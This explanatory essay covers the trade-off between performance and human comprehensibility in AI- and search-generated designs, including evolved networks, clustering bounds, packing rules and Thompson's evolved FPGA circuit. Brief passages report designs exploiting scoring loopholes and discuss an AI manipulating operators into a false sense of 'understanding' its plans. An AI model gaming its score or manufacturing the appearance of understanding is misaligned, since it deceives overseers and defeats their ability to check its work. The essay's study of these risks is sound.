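# The cost of requiring AI-generated designs to be understandable to people

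## What is traded when a machine's design must be understandable

AI systems now design many things that people once designed by hand, including chip layouts, algorithms, software, mathematical proofs, proteins and scientific instruments. Most of these systems work by search, which means they generate many candidate designs, score each one on a measure such as speed, accuracy or total wire length, and keep those that score best. The resulting design may outperform anything an engineer has produced, but engineers may be unable to work out how it functions.

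People who want to use an AI-generated design can choose it based on its score and test results, or they can insist on a design that someone understands and accept a lower score if no understandable design does as well. How much lower the score is depends on the kind of artifact and on what counts as understanding, a term that engineers and AI researchers use in several senses.

### How a search arrives at a design

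A small experiment in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) shows every step. The candidates were neural networks, webs of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each network received the eight pixels of an artificial retina as inputs and had to output "true" when certain patterns appeared on both the left half and the right half. Its score was the percentage of the 256 possible images that it classified correctly.

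The search began with a population of 1,000 random networks. In each generation, the program tended to make more copies of the higher-scoring networks, and it altered the copies at random. A copy had a 20 percent chance of gaining a connection, a 20 percent chance of losing one, and smaller chances of changes to its individual weights and thresholds. Each run lasted 25,000 generations, and the team did 50 runs. Selection accounted for nearly all of the networks' success. There were about 10^90 possible networks, and when the team drew more than two billion of them at random, the best classified only 62 of the 256 images correctly. The evolved networks routinely reached 93 percent or better.

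An engineer with the same task would probably build one detector for the left half, another for the right, and a last unit to combine their outputs. In 50 runs, selection on score alone never produced a network that kept the left and right inputs apart. To find out why, Clune and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring network at each combination of total connection length and modularity (the degree to which a network falls into separate clusters). They found perfect scores throughout that range, in both modular and tangled networks, so selection on score alone gives a modular network no advantage over a tangled one with the same score. Once the team added a penalty for total connection length, 56 percent of the runs separated left from right. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports a similar result for modules nested inside other modules, which evolved only when connections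 were penalized. Connection length bears only indirectly on understanding, however. Clune and colleagues remark that the modular networks are easier to understand, but they did not test this with people.

More recent systems replace random alteration with a language model. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) describes this process for optimisation algorithms. The model writes candidate algorithms as program code, a benchmark gives each one a single score, and the model works from the best performers in the next round. Because the model learned from code that people wrote, its proposals recombine familiar pieces and may start out readable, but the selection step does not reward keeping them readable. According to the paper, current methods of this kind rarely show why an algorithm works or which of its components matter.

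### How people keep designs within reach

Human designers cannot test thousands of variants a second, and they have to hold the design in their heads while they work on it, so they divide it into parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak. Someone studying such a system can treat each part as a unit with a certain overall behaviour and ignore its internal details. The parts can consist of smaller parts, which can be divided further.

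Simon illustrated the practical advantage of building in layers with two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. One assembles each watch in a single pass, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. The other builds stable groups of ten pieces, then groups of ten groups, and loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon expected evolved systems to tend towards layers for the same reason. Computer searches are largely free of that pressure, because a stored candidate does not fall apart between alterations. Simon also thought that important systems without layers might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

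The classic treatment in software is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). Parnas divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The conventional division followed the flowchart, with one module for each processing step and all of them reading shared tables. In his alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others. Changing how the program stores text in memory would require changes to every module in the flowchart version, but to only one in the alternative. To understand the flowchart version's output module, a reader also has to know something about three other modules. Parnas thought the alternative did not have this problem, but said this was his subjective judgment.

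The alternative would usually run more slowly if programmers implemented it in the ordinary way, because the machine would spend much of its time switching between modules. Parnas proposed a tool that would let people write separate modules and then merge them for execution. He pointed out that the two versions could even be identical in the form the machine runs, since that form "need only be used for running". People need other forms to change and understand the program. A search often produces only the form the machine runs, so somebody then has to construct a readable one, if that is possible.

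### Correct, checkable, explained, comprehensible

The retina networks help to distinguish four properties that are easily confused. An artifact is *correct* if it meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it must do. It is *checkable* if a person or a program can confirm that it is correct. A tangled network with a perfect score has both properties, since a computer can run all 256 images through it in about a thousandth of a second without anyone needing to know how it works. A program that accepts billions of different inputs may be just as correct but much harder to check.

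An artifact is *explained afterwards* if a person or program has produced an account of it once the search is over. The account can be incomplete, like the one Adrian Thompson could give of a circuit he evolved in the 1990s. It can also mislead. Some people explain a complex predictive model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs, but Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues warn in *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) that the two models may agree on almost all inputs and still behave very differently on some.

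Even an accurate explanation may not help its reader, and it may make them perform worse. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had a program learn rules for choosing the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. Language models then turned the rules into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, rated them above the hand-made templates used in earlier studies. In an exploratory trial, however, people who studied the explanations did no better than people who learned from examples alone. Short explanations by experts did help, but only learners who had performed better at the start. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a machine-learned strategy for a game equivalent to noughts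 and crosses. The strategy helped when it was short and easy to carry out in the head, but otherwise people played significantly worse than those who had received no help.

An artifact is *comprehensible* only if a reader can do something with it. This criterion goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 reserved the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning that teaches people what it has found, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that experiments can therefore test comprehensibility.

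### Understandable to whom, how fast, and for what

The experiments need a measurable definition of comprehensibility. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility for a given population of people as their average accuracy when they use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They record the study time separately.

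Their trials show that how well people understand a program depends heavily on the reader. In one trial, 78 cognitive science students answered seven questions about each of several short logic programs that defined family relationships such as "grandparent". Some students saw familiar words such as "father" and "mother", while others saw the same logic with labels such as "q1" and "q2". Average scores were higher with the familiar words on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who had more programming experience, 13 answered everything correctly, and most worked out the right family terms even from the meaningless labels. A later trial used the grandparent rule in an invented chemistry problem. Students could not find the rule from examples but applied it correctly after reading the machine's version,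 which shows that machine-written rules can teach people something when they are this short.

Time and task also matter, and researchers on program comprehension set them differently. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), programmers read eight pieces of Java code and answered four timed questions about each with the code in view. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes a quiz with a limit of two to three minutes and questions on maintenance, summarization, mental execution and structure. Under Muggleton's definition, participants would have had to put the text away. A reader might well pass one of these tests and fail another. The reader's history with the artifact may also matter. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment comparing programmers on code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a language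 model, and code they have never seen.

The claim that people understand a design is therefore incomplete without a specified reader, time limit and task. The tasks that matter most for engineering are predicting what the artifact will do, modifying it without breaking it, and finding its faults. Someone who predicts a program's ordinary behaviour very well can still miss a fault that appears only on a rare input.

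### The price as a ratio

With those three things fixed, one can define a price. Let S* be the best score that any design achieves, and S_R the best score among the designs that the stated reader can understand, in the stated time and for the stated task. Then

price of comprehensibility = (S* − S_R) / S*

If the fastest possible version of a program handles 1,000 requests a second, and the fastest version its maintainers can understand handles 920, then requiring the program to be understandable reduces its throughput by 8 percent. For measures where lower is better, such as wire length, the loss is the amount by which the best understandable design exceeds the best possible one.

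Mathematicians have studied a similar quantity for clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups. They call a grouping explainable if a small tree of yes-or-no questions produces it, with each question comparing one measurement with a threshold. Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, define the price as the unavoidable loss in quality when the grouping must take this form. In a standard version of the problem called k-medians, a grouping is better when the total distance from the points to their group centers is smaller. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proves that this total for the best explainable grouping is at most 1 + H times the total for the best grouping of any kind, where k is the number of groups and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(k − 1). For five groups, 1 + H is about 3.1. The bound covers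 the worst possible data, and the loss on an ordinary data set may be far smaller. This definition of explainability also assumes that people understand threshold trees. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) notes that researchers have long asserted a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy without an accepted definition of interpretability.

Bertsimas and colleagues describe the trade-off as a curve that shows the best achievable accuracy at each permitted level of complexity. One of their toy examples predicts a child's age from height and weight. A formula with both measurements has an average squared error of 0.25, and a formula with neither has 2.04. Their figures imply that the best formula with height alone has an error of about 0.42. A reader who can manage only one coefficient must therefore accept a less accurate formula, but the size of the loss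 depends on how accuracy is scored. The height-only formula's error is 67 percent higher, but the share of the variation in age that it explains is 80 percent instead of 88, a relative loss of about 9 percent. Comparisons of the loss across different kinds of artifact are unreliable for this reason.

Understandable designs are a subset of all designs, so the best of them cannot outperform the best design overall. But the best possible design is usually unknown, and engineers can only compare the best designs their searches have found. In the retina experiment, the median run reached a perfect score with the extra constraint of a penalty on connections, against 98 percent without it. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to tune. They do not dispute the common view that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular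 one, but their search did not find that non-modular design.

### Costs outside the ratio

The ratio compares finished designs, so it omits the work of producing them. Someone has to find the understandable design, or write the translation that makes a design understandable. That work delays the project, so a design that scores as well as the best could still arrive months late. The hand-made explanation templates in Michie's tradition, for instance, required an expert's effort for every new subject.

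Doing without understanding also has drawbacks. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports on practitioners in regulized industries who use AI tools to generate design artifacts. Nine of ten participants complained that the tools lacked transparency, and practitioners in every field covered said they had to check the output extensively by hand, which used up part of the time the tools had saved. One described a tool that misrepresented how a car's stability control relates to its brakes. The study interviewed only a few people and did not measure the hours lost, but mistakes like that cost much more if nobody catches them before production.

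A performance score also leaves out how hard a design is to repair or change. Clune and colleagues took networks that already had perfect scores and changed their task from detecting patterns on both sides of the retina to detecting a pattern on either side. Networks evolved with a penalty on connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, and the others took 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5. A search made these changes, not an engineer, so the results don't directly measure how hard the networks would be for people to maintain, but they do show that designs with identical scores can differ widely in how hard they are to alter.

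People may also learn less. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers working on an existing body of code finished a task in about 632 seconds with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and about 1,282 seconds without it, but their understanding of the code did not improve. One programmer said the tool let them write code without having to think about the other parts it interacted with. The loss could be larger for scientific discoveries, because a result that people understand may help them with problems the machine never worked on.

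### Why alignment researchers care

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, are particularly interested in designs that people can understand. The score used to judge a design is only a proxy for its purpose, so a design can score well without serving that purpose. Someone who understands the design may notice this by reading it. Otherwise, they have to rely on tests, which may omit whatever the score omitted.

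*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a piece of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky reposted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, gives design principles for a powerful but limited AI. One principle is that the AI should look for adequate solutions and never for the best one. It argues that a very hard search ends at an extreme solution, where other things are likely to break. Another principle is that solutions should have reasonably short descriptions in the operators' own concepts. If the AI instead had to explain a plan that no human could follow, it would be choosing words for their power to produce a state that counts as "understanding" in its operators, which the text calls dangerous. The text supports its principles with arguments but no experiments. The 2025 trial with circuit faults did find a mild, harmless instance of this problem, in which AI judges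 gave high ratings to explanations that taught people nothing extra. Researchers disagree about how far tests and formal proofs can compensate for a design that people can't understand.

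## Packing plans and decision rules: measuring the price exactly

For small optimisation problems, engineers can calculate exactly how much worse a solution gets when people must be able to understand it, because a computer can find the best solution and prove that nothing beats it. One such problem is packing items of various sizes into bins of fixed capacity so that the total size packed is as large as possible. Hospitals solve a version of this problem when they assign patients to nurses.

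Suppose there are two bins of capacity 10 and six items of sizes 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2. One plan puts a 6 and a 4 in each bin. Another puts a 6 and a 4 in the first bin, and a 6 and both 2s in the second. Both plans fill the bins, for a total of 20, so choosing the simpler plan, which packs both bins the same way, does not reduce the total packed.

The simpler plan also follows from the familiar rule of filling each bin in turn with the largest remaining item that fits. Planners have long used rules like this, and AI systems such as FunSearch now search for better ones. Someone who knows the rule can predict the whole plan, but the rule does not always find the best plan. With one bin of capacity 10 and items of sizes 6, 5 and 5, it packs the 6, and then neither 5 fits. The best plan packs both 5s and fills the bin. The price of insisting on the rule is therefore (10 − 6)/10, or 40 percent.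 If the largest item had size 9 instead of 6, the price would be 10 percent.

With a single bin, the price of this rule is always below 50 percent, provided each item fits in the bin by itself. When an item does not fit with the items already in the bin, those items are at least as large as it is, so they must fill more than half of the bin.

The plan with two 5s is easy to understand once someone has found it. The 40 percent loss comes from requiring that a reader be able to predict the plan with one particular rule. If the reader also knew to look for pairs that fill the bin exactly, there would be no loss.

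### Choosing among equally good plans

When several plans tie for the best score, a solver can return the one people find easiest to follow, if it can identify that plan. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that distinguish such plans. Their problems had four to six bins and seven to nine items, and a solver listed up to 100 optimal plans for each. Participants first solved seven problems themselves. They then saw pairs of optimal plans side by side and chose the one they found easier to understand, saying whether it was "definitely" or "slightly" easier. After an exploratory study, the team preregistered its hypotheses and ran a second study with 87 new participants. It excluded 14, leaving 73 people and 1,668 judgments.

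Three properties predicted the judgments:

- **Visual order:** how closely the bins and items on the screen were sorted by size.
- **Agreement with the largest-first rule:** how few assignments one would have to add or remove to turn the plan into the one the rule produces. In the two-bin example, the second plan is three changes away from the first, because one 4 has to go in and two 2s have to come out.
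- **Simple bins:** a statistical measure designed to favor bins that hold few items and are nearly full or nearly empty.

Visual order had the largest effect. If a plan was one standard deviation more disordered than the alternative, the odds of a participant preferring it fell by 31 percent. The odds fell by 27 percent if it agreed with the rule less by the same margin, and by 21 percent if its bins were less simple by that margin. These effects correspond to changes of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points in the probability of choosing a plan. They leave most of the variation in choices unexplained, although 64 of the 73 participants gave consistent answers across linked pairs.

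Response times gave weaker evidence. People answered about 4 percent faster for each standard deviation of difference in agreement with the rule. The other two properties had no reliable effect, although all three had been associated with faster answers in the exploratory study. Webcam recordings of where people looked showed no reliable connection with any of the properties.

The study measured which plans people judged easier but did not test whether people understood them, so participants may simply have preferred plans that looked tidy. Pegler and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people to complete partial plans, find errors or adapt plans to new requirements. The participants were not professional planners, who might judge larger problems differently. Still, the results suggest two steps that are easy to try and do not lower the score. The display can sort the bins and items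 without changing the plan, and a solver can break ties in favor of plans that resemble the largest-first rule.

### The trade-off between error and readability

If no simple design ties for the best score, somebody has to decide how much performance to give up. Bertsimas and colleagues calculate the options by assuming that people read a model in steps. For a formula, a step adds or changes one coefficient. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, a step adds one question. Each step produces an intermediate model with its own error. If c₁ is the error after the first step, c₂ the error after the second, and so on up to the last step K, the difficulty of reading the model is

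L = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + ... + γᴷc_K

The user chooses γ. When γ is very large, models with fewer steps always count as easier. When it is very small, a model counts as easier mainly if its first steps already give a good approximation. With L as the measure of complexity, the team can draw its trade-off curve.

This measure can distinguish between models of the same size. For example, two decision trees that tell apart two species of iris each contain three questions and misclassify 2 of 50 flowers, but one is already fairly accurate after its first question, while the other does badly until later questions are added. The order of the steps matters too. In the example of the child's age, the best formula has a negative coefficient for weight, even though heavier children tend to be older. Adding height first reduces the error from 2.04 to 1.13, while adding weight first raises it to 4.74.

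On data about Californian schools, the readable formula's error was only about 2 percent higher than the lowest possible for a formula of its type. The starting formula predicted a school's average test score from the percentage of students with subsidized lunches, with an error of 0.122. Four steps brought in the district's average income, the percentage of English learners and the spending per student, and reduced the error to 0.097, compared with the lowest possible error of 0.095. The team did not test whether people understand formulas better when they can read them in steps like these. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019), a companion paper, acknowledges that practitioners sometimes prefer a more complex model, such as a deeper tree, because they can justify it more convincingly.

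### Restricting an optimiser to short rules

Some problems recur with different data, such as finding the fastest route through a city. An optimiser can compute a new solution each time, but the people who carry it out may not see why today's plan differs from yesterday's. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, have the optimiser prepare a few solutions in advance, along with a short decision tree for choosing between them. The search that produces the tree can be complicated, since people only have to follow the tree.

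In their illustration, a company must choose two of five projects at the lowest total cost, and the costs differ across ten scenarios. The optimiser produces this rule:

| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Project 2 costs 5.5 or less | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
| Project 2 costs more than 5.5 | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

Over the ten scenarios, the choices in the table cost 63 in total. Picking the cheapest pair in each scenario would cost 53, so the price of the rule is 19 percent. Changing one cell of the table gives a better rule that is just as easy to follow. The top right cell applies in two scenarios, and its pair, projects 2 and 5, costs 8 in one and 7 in the other. Projects 2 and 4 would cost 4 and 6. This change lowers the total to 58 and the price to about 9 percent, so half of the published rule's price came from a poor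 choice among equally simple rules.

Goerigk and Hartisch then used simulated street grids to measure how much performance is lost by requiring an understandable rule. They scored each method on a scale where 0 percent means no improvement over always taking the one route that is best on average, and 100 percent means taking the fastest route every time. They compared decision trees that choose between four routes with a method that could assign four routes to traffic conditions in any way. The trees scored one to two percentage points lower on the scenarios used to build them, and about three points lower on new scenarios when they had enough data to learn from. The actual loss may be larger, because the unrestricted method had only as much computing time as the tree search needed and may not have found its best solution. The simulated traffic also came in five distinct types, which makes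 it easier for a short rule to do well.

Real traffic was harder. Goerigk and Hartisch used 4,363 snapshots of traffic speeds in Chicago, half to build the rules and half to test them. In the test, trees with four routes closed only 17.6 percent of the gap between always taking the single best route and taking the fastest route every time. Trees based only on the day and time, which drivers could apply without any traffic data, closed 2.7 percent. They attribute this to volatile traffic, which makes a rule like "before 7am" less useful than one might expect. They did not run the unrestricted method on the Chicago data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the simple trees and how much to having only four routes. They also don't give the gap in minutes, which a driver would need to judge whether the loss matters.

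### How high the price can go

Experiments measure the price only on the data researchers used, but proofs about clustering cover all possible data. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* derives its limit of 1 + H for threshold trees from a simple random method. The method starts from the best grouping, whether or not a tree could produce it. It then draws random thresholds that separate the centers of the k groups until each center has its own branch of the tree. Sometimes a threshold also separates a point from its own center, and the point must join a more distant group.

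H comes from the worst case, in which a point lies at distance d from its own center and at a much larger distance D from the k − 1 other centers, each of which lies along a different measurement. The chance that a random threshold falls in a gap is proportional to the gap's width. While m distant centers remain in the same branch as the point, the next threshold therefore has a chance of about d/(mD) of separating the point from its own center. Separation raises the point's distance to its assigned center from d to D, so this step adds about d/m to the expected distance. As the method proceeds, m falls from k − 1 to 1, so the additions grow from d/(k − 1) to d/2 and finally d, and their sum is d × H. With the original distance d included, the expected distance is (1 + H) × d.

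More sophisticated methods cannot do much better in general. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), which introduced the threshold-tree definition, proved that the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. The 2023 paper strengthened this result by giving data for which every threshold tree costs at least about ln k (the natural logarithm of k) times as much as the best grouping. For 100 groups, ln k is 4.6 and 1 + H is 6.2.

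The worst-case price is much higher when the score penalizes large errors heavily. The limits above are for k-medians. In k-means, the score is the total squared distance, so a point in the wrong group can add far more to it. The worst-case price then grows at least in proportion to k. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) extends the analysis to higher powers of distance. For a power p greater than 2, the price grows at least as fast as k to the power p − 1.

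Many practical data sets have good explainable groupings, but these can be hard to find. No fast algorithm can guarantee a cost below about half of ln k times that of the best explainable grouping, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Relaxing the definition of "explainable" can lower the price. *SpEx* (2025) describes work on more expressive trees that reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, and so have no price, but adds that the result is arguably less explainable.

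### Why a simple design may score nearly as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many prediction problems, requiring an understandable model does not reduce accuracy. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) starts from the near-optimal set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. She and her colleagues call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which four people describe the same murder differently. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. The statistician Leo Breiman had used the name in 2001 to describe how many different models can be about equally accurate, but he believed that accurate models generally have to be complex.

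*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults with about 70 to 74 percent accuracy. A decision tree with only seven endpoints achieved about 72 percent. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organizers had thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable. For a data set on criminal reoffending, a program listed 1,365 small trees with nearly the best score, so that experts could choose one that fit their knowledge of the subject.

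The mathematical argument comes from *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019). Suppose every complex model has a simple counterpart that makes almost the same predictions. If the near-optimal set is large enough to contain some complex model and everything that behaves almost like it, it must also contain a simple model. The paper illustrates why size matters with 100,000 models, of which 1 percent are near-optimal. If 526 of the models are simple and spread randomly through the collection, the chance that at least one simple model is near-optimal exceeds 99 percent. If only one of the 100,000 models were near-optimal, that chance would be about half a percent. Semenova and colleagues concede that the random spread is artificial and use it as a stand-in for how simple models may be distributed among complex ones.

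Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says the argument requires that simple models can approximate complex ones and that the outcomes are noisy. Nobody can predict exactly who will repay a loan, so beyond a certain point a more complex model only fits chance patterns in the data. Rudin saw this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple technique, and the power company's engineers understood the simple model well enough to help correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate. Image recognition is different, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Very complex neural networks dominate there, and Rudin accepts that the near-optimal set may be smaller for such problems.

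Many designs are more like the photograph than the loan because they can be measured exactly. Examples of such measurements are the total size of the items in a packing plan and the number of steps a program takes on a given input. Noise is therefore no reason to expect many near-optimal designs, but there may still be many because the problem has some slack. The two-bin example has more than one perfect plan, and in the retina experiment both modular and tangled networks achieved perfect scores. Rudin's argument also applies in such cases if some of the good designs are simple.

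The argument fails when very few designs come close to the best. With one bin and items of 6, 5 and 5, one plan packs 10 and all others pack 6 or less, so only that plan is within 10 percent of the best. It happens to be simple, but having so few near-optimal plans gives no assurance that one will be. The argument also fails when a small change can ruin a design. The proof by Semenova and colleagues assumes that models with similar predictions have similar scores, which is reasonable for a formula whose coefficients change slightly. But changing one instruction in a program can make it useless, so a simple program that closely resembles an excellent one may not work at all.

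Even a large near-optimal set is useful only if people can accept the margin that defines it. In the loan example, each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so a smaller difference between two models hardly matters. But a program that is 2 percent faster saves time on every run, and a company that runs it on thousands of computers may not want to give up that saving.

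For predictive models, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a quick way to judge whether a simple model is worth looking for. If several very different learning algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the set of near-optimal models is probably large. Designers could similarly run several independent searches and check whether they produce different designs with nearly equal scores. But failing to find a simple design would not prove that none exists. For example, Breiman rated decision trees as good but not great predictors based on results from CART, his own tree-building program from 1984. Rudin points out that CART never searched for the best possible tree, and that newer programs find small, accurate trees within minutes.

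## The evolved circuit that was only partly explained

People know what each part of a packing plan or a decision tree does, because the parts are items and bins or plain questions. Such designs can still be hard to follow because of how the parts are combined. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit in which even what the parts did was unclear. He and a colleague later spent months working out how it operates, but there was one step they could not explain.

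### How the search worked

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells. A computer sets what each cell does, and which neighbors it exchanges signals with, by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search confined to a 10 by 10 corner of cells on the chip. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified a complete circuit. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

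The circuit had one input and one output. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count ticks during each cycle of the tone. Thompson provided no clock or external timing components. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while a cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

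The search began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The computer then totalled the readings for each tone and multiplied each total by a calibration constant. The score was the difference between the two, ignoring its sign. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output was high for one tone and low for the other, no matter which.

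The two constants differed by only about 0.7 percent, but the search failed without this correction. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that copied its input to its output received a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson had also tried a cruder score that registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, but that failed too. He concluded that the score had to reward very small improvements.

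The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two strings together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each. Testing took five seconds per circuit, or about four minutes per generation. The run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, but the oscilloscope showed very odd waveforms. Thompson wrote that those at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

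### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any of these paths. A program then set randomly chosen cells to a constant value, one after another, and kept each change if the score did not fall. The program missed the individual effects of cells with very little influence, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. In the end, he could hold all but 32 cells constant without changing the circuit's behaviour.

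Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output, yet holding one of them at a constant value caused severe errors. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

Engineers normally design digital circuits so that such effects do not matter. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input strongly, so its output usually goes to one of two extremes, which designers treat as 0 and 1. They restrict feedback and use a clock to give every gate time to settle. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains that these restrictions, like the modules that Simon and Parnas described, keep a design manageable for people. Thompson's search rewarded only the output and produced a circuit with many feedback paths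 and no evident modules.

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but he conceded that "genius designers" might prove him wrong. He did not compare it with a hand-designed circuit built under the same restrictions, so it is unknown how much extra silicon a comprehensible design would need. The restrictions also made the task unusually hard for people. Outside the experiment, an engineer would add a clock, so the extra hardware for a comprehensible design would be the clock and perhaps some more cells.

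### Dependence on one piece of silicon

The circuit tolerated some variation. At its usual temperature, the output was steady at 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz, which left a wide margin around the two tones used in the search. The circuit also worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the run. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit had no time reference except the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

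The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 further generations, about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. Nobody had to know what had gone wrong to make the repair. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. If every chip needed this repair, a manufacturer would have to run a further search for each circuit it sold.

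Other evolved circuits have had similar problems. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes circuits evolved to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. Their actual frequency depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. The circuits also exploited a loophole in the scoring by running at a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency, which the measurement registered as the target.

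Experiments of this kind became difficult when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, because makers of other FPGAs kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a modern chip whose bits other engineers had deciphered. They evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second, with a score that counted pulses over one second but did not reward even spacing. The best circuit got the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later measurements its frequency missed the target by up to 100 Hz.

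The team then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. A simple oscillator that the team had designed by hand, also without a clock, ran on all four chips it was tried on, at frequencies within about 6 percent of one another. Differences between chips affected both designs, but they affected the one people understood far less. The comparison covers only one design of each kind, and the hand-made oscillator did not have to meet a target frequency. When they published, Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate Thompson's tone circuit, which takes much longer to evolve.

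### What the analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the tone circuit for months. Even then, they described how it worked as "bizarre", Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware*.

They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops, but a high input breaks all of them through gates such as AND and OR, where one input can settle the result regardless of the other. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, every gate in A and B reaches a fixed value and keeps it until the input goes low again. Part C, a loop that can hold a steady value, supplies the output.

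Thompson and Layzell had noticed that the output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low, so they tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during the search. The output went high after a 50-microsecond pulse, which is as long as the high half of a 10 kHz cycle, and low after a 500-microsecond pulse, which is as long as the high half of a 1 kHz cycle. The correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and the length of the low periods had no effect. The circuit was therefore measuring the length of each high pulse rather than frequency itself.

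This was puzzling, because all the gates appeared to be static during the pulse. Nothing in the logic diagram could have been keeping time.

The two researchers looked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change, fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from each loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse. To check for very brief glitches circulating unseen, they built a detector out of two cells on the chip, and it registered nothing.

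They then tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation and in a copy built from separate small chips. Neither ever distinguished the pulses, even when they varied the simulation's delays and stray capacitances. The timing therefore seemed to depend on some physical property of the FPGA that both lacked.

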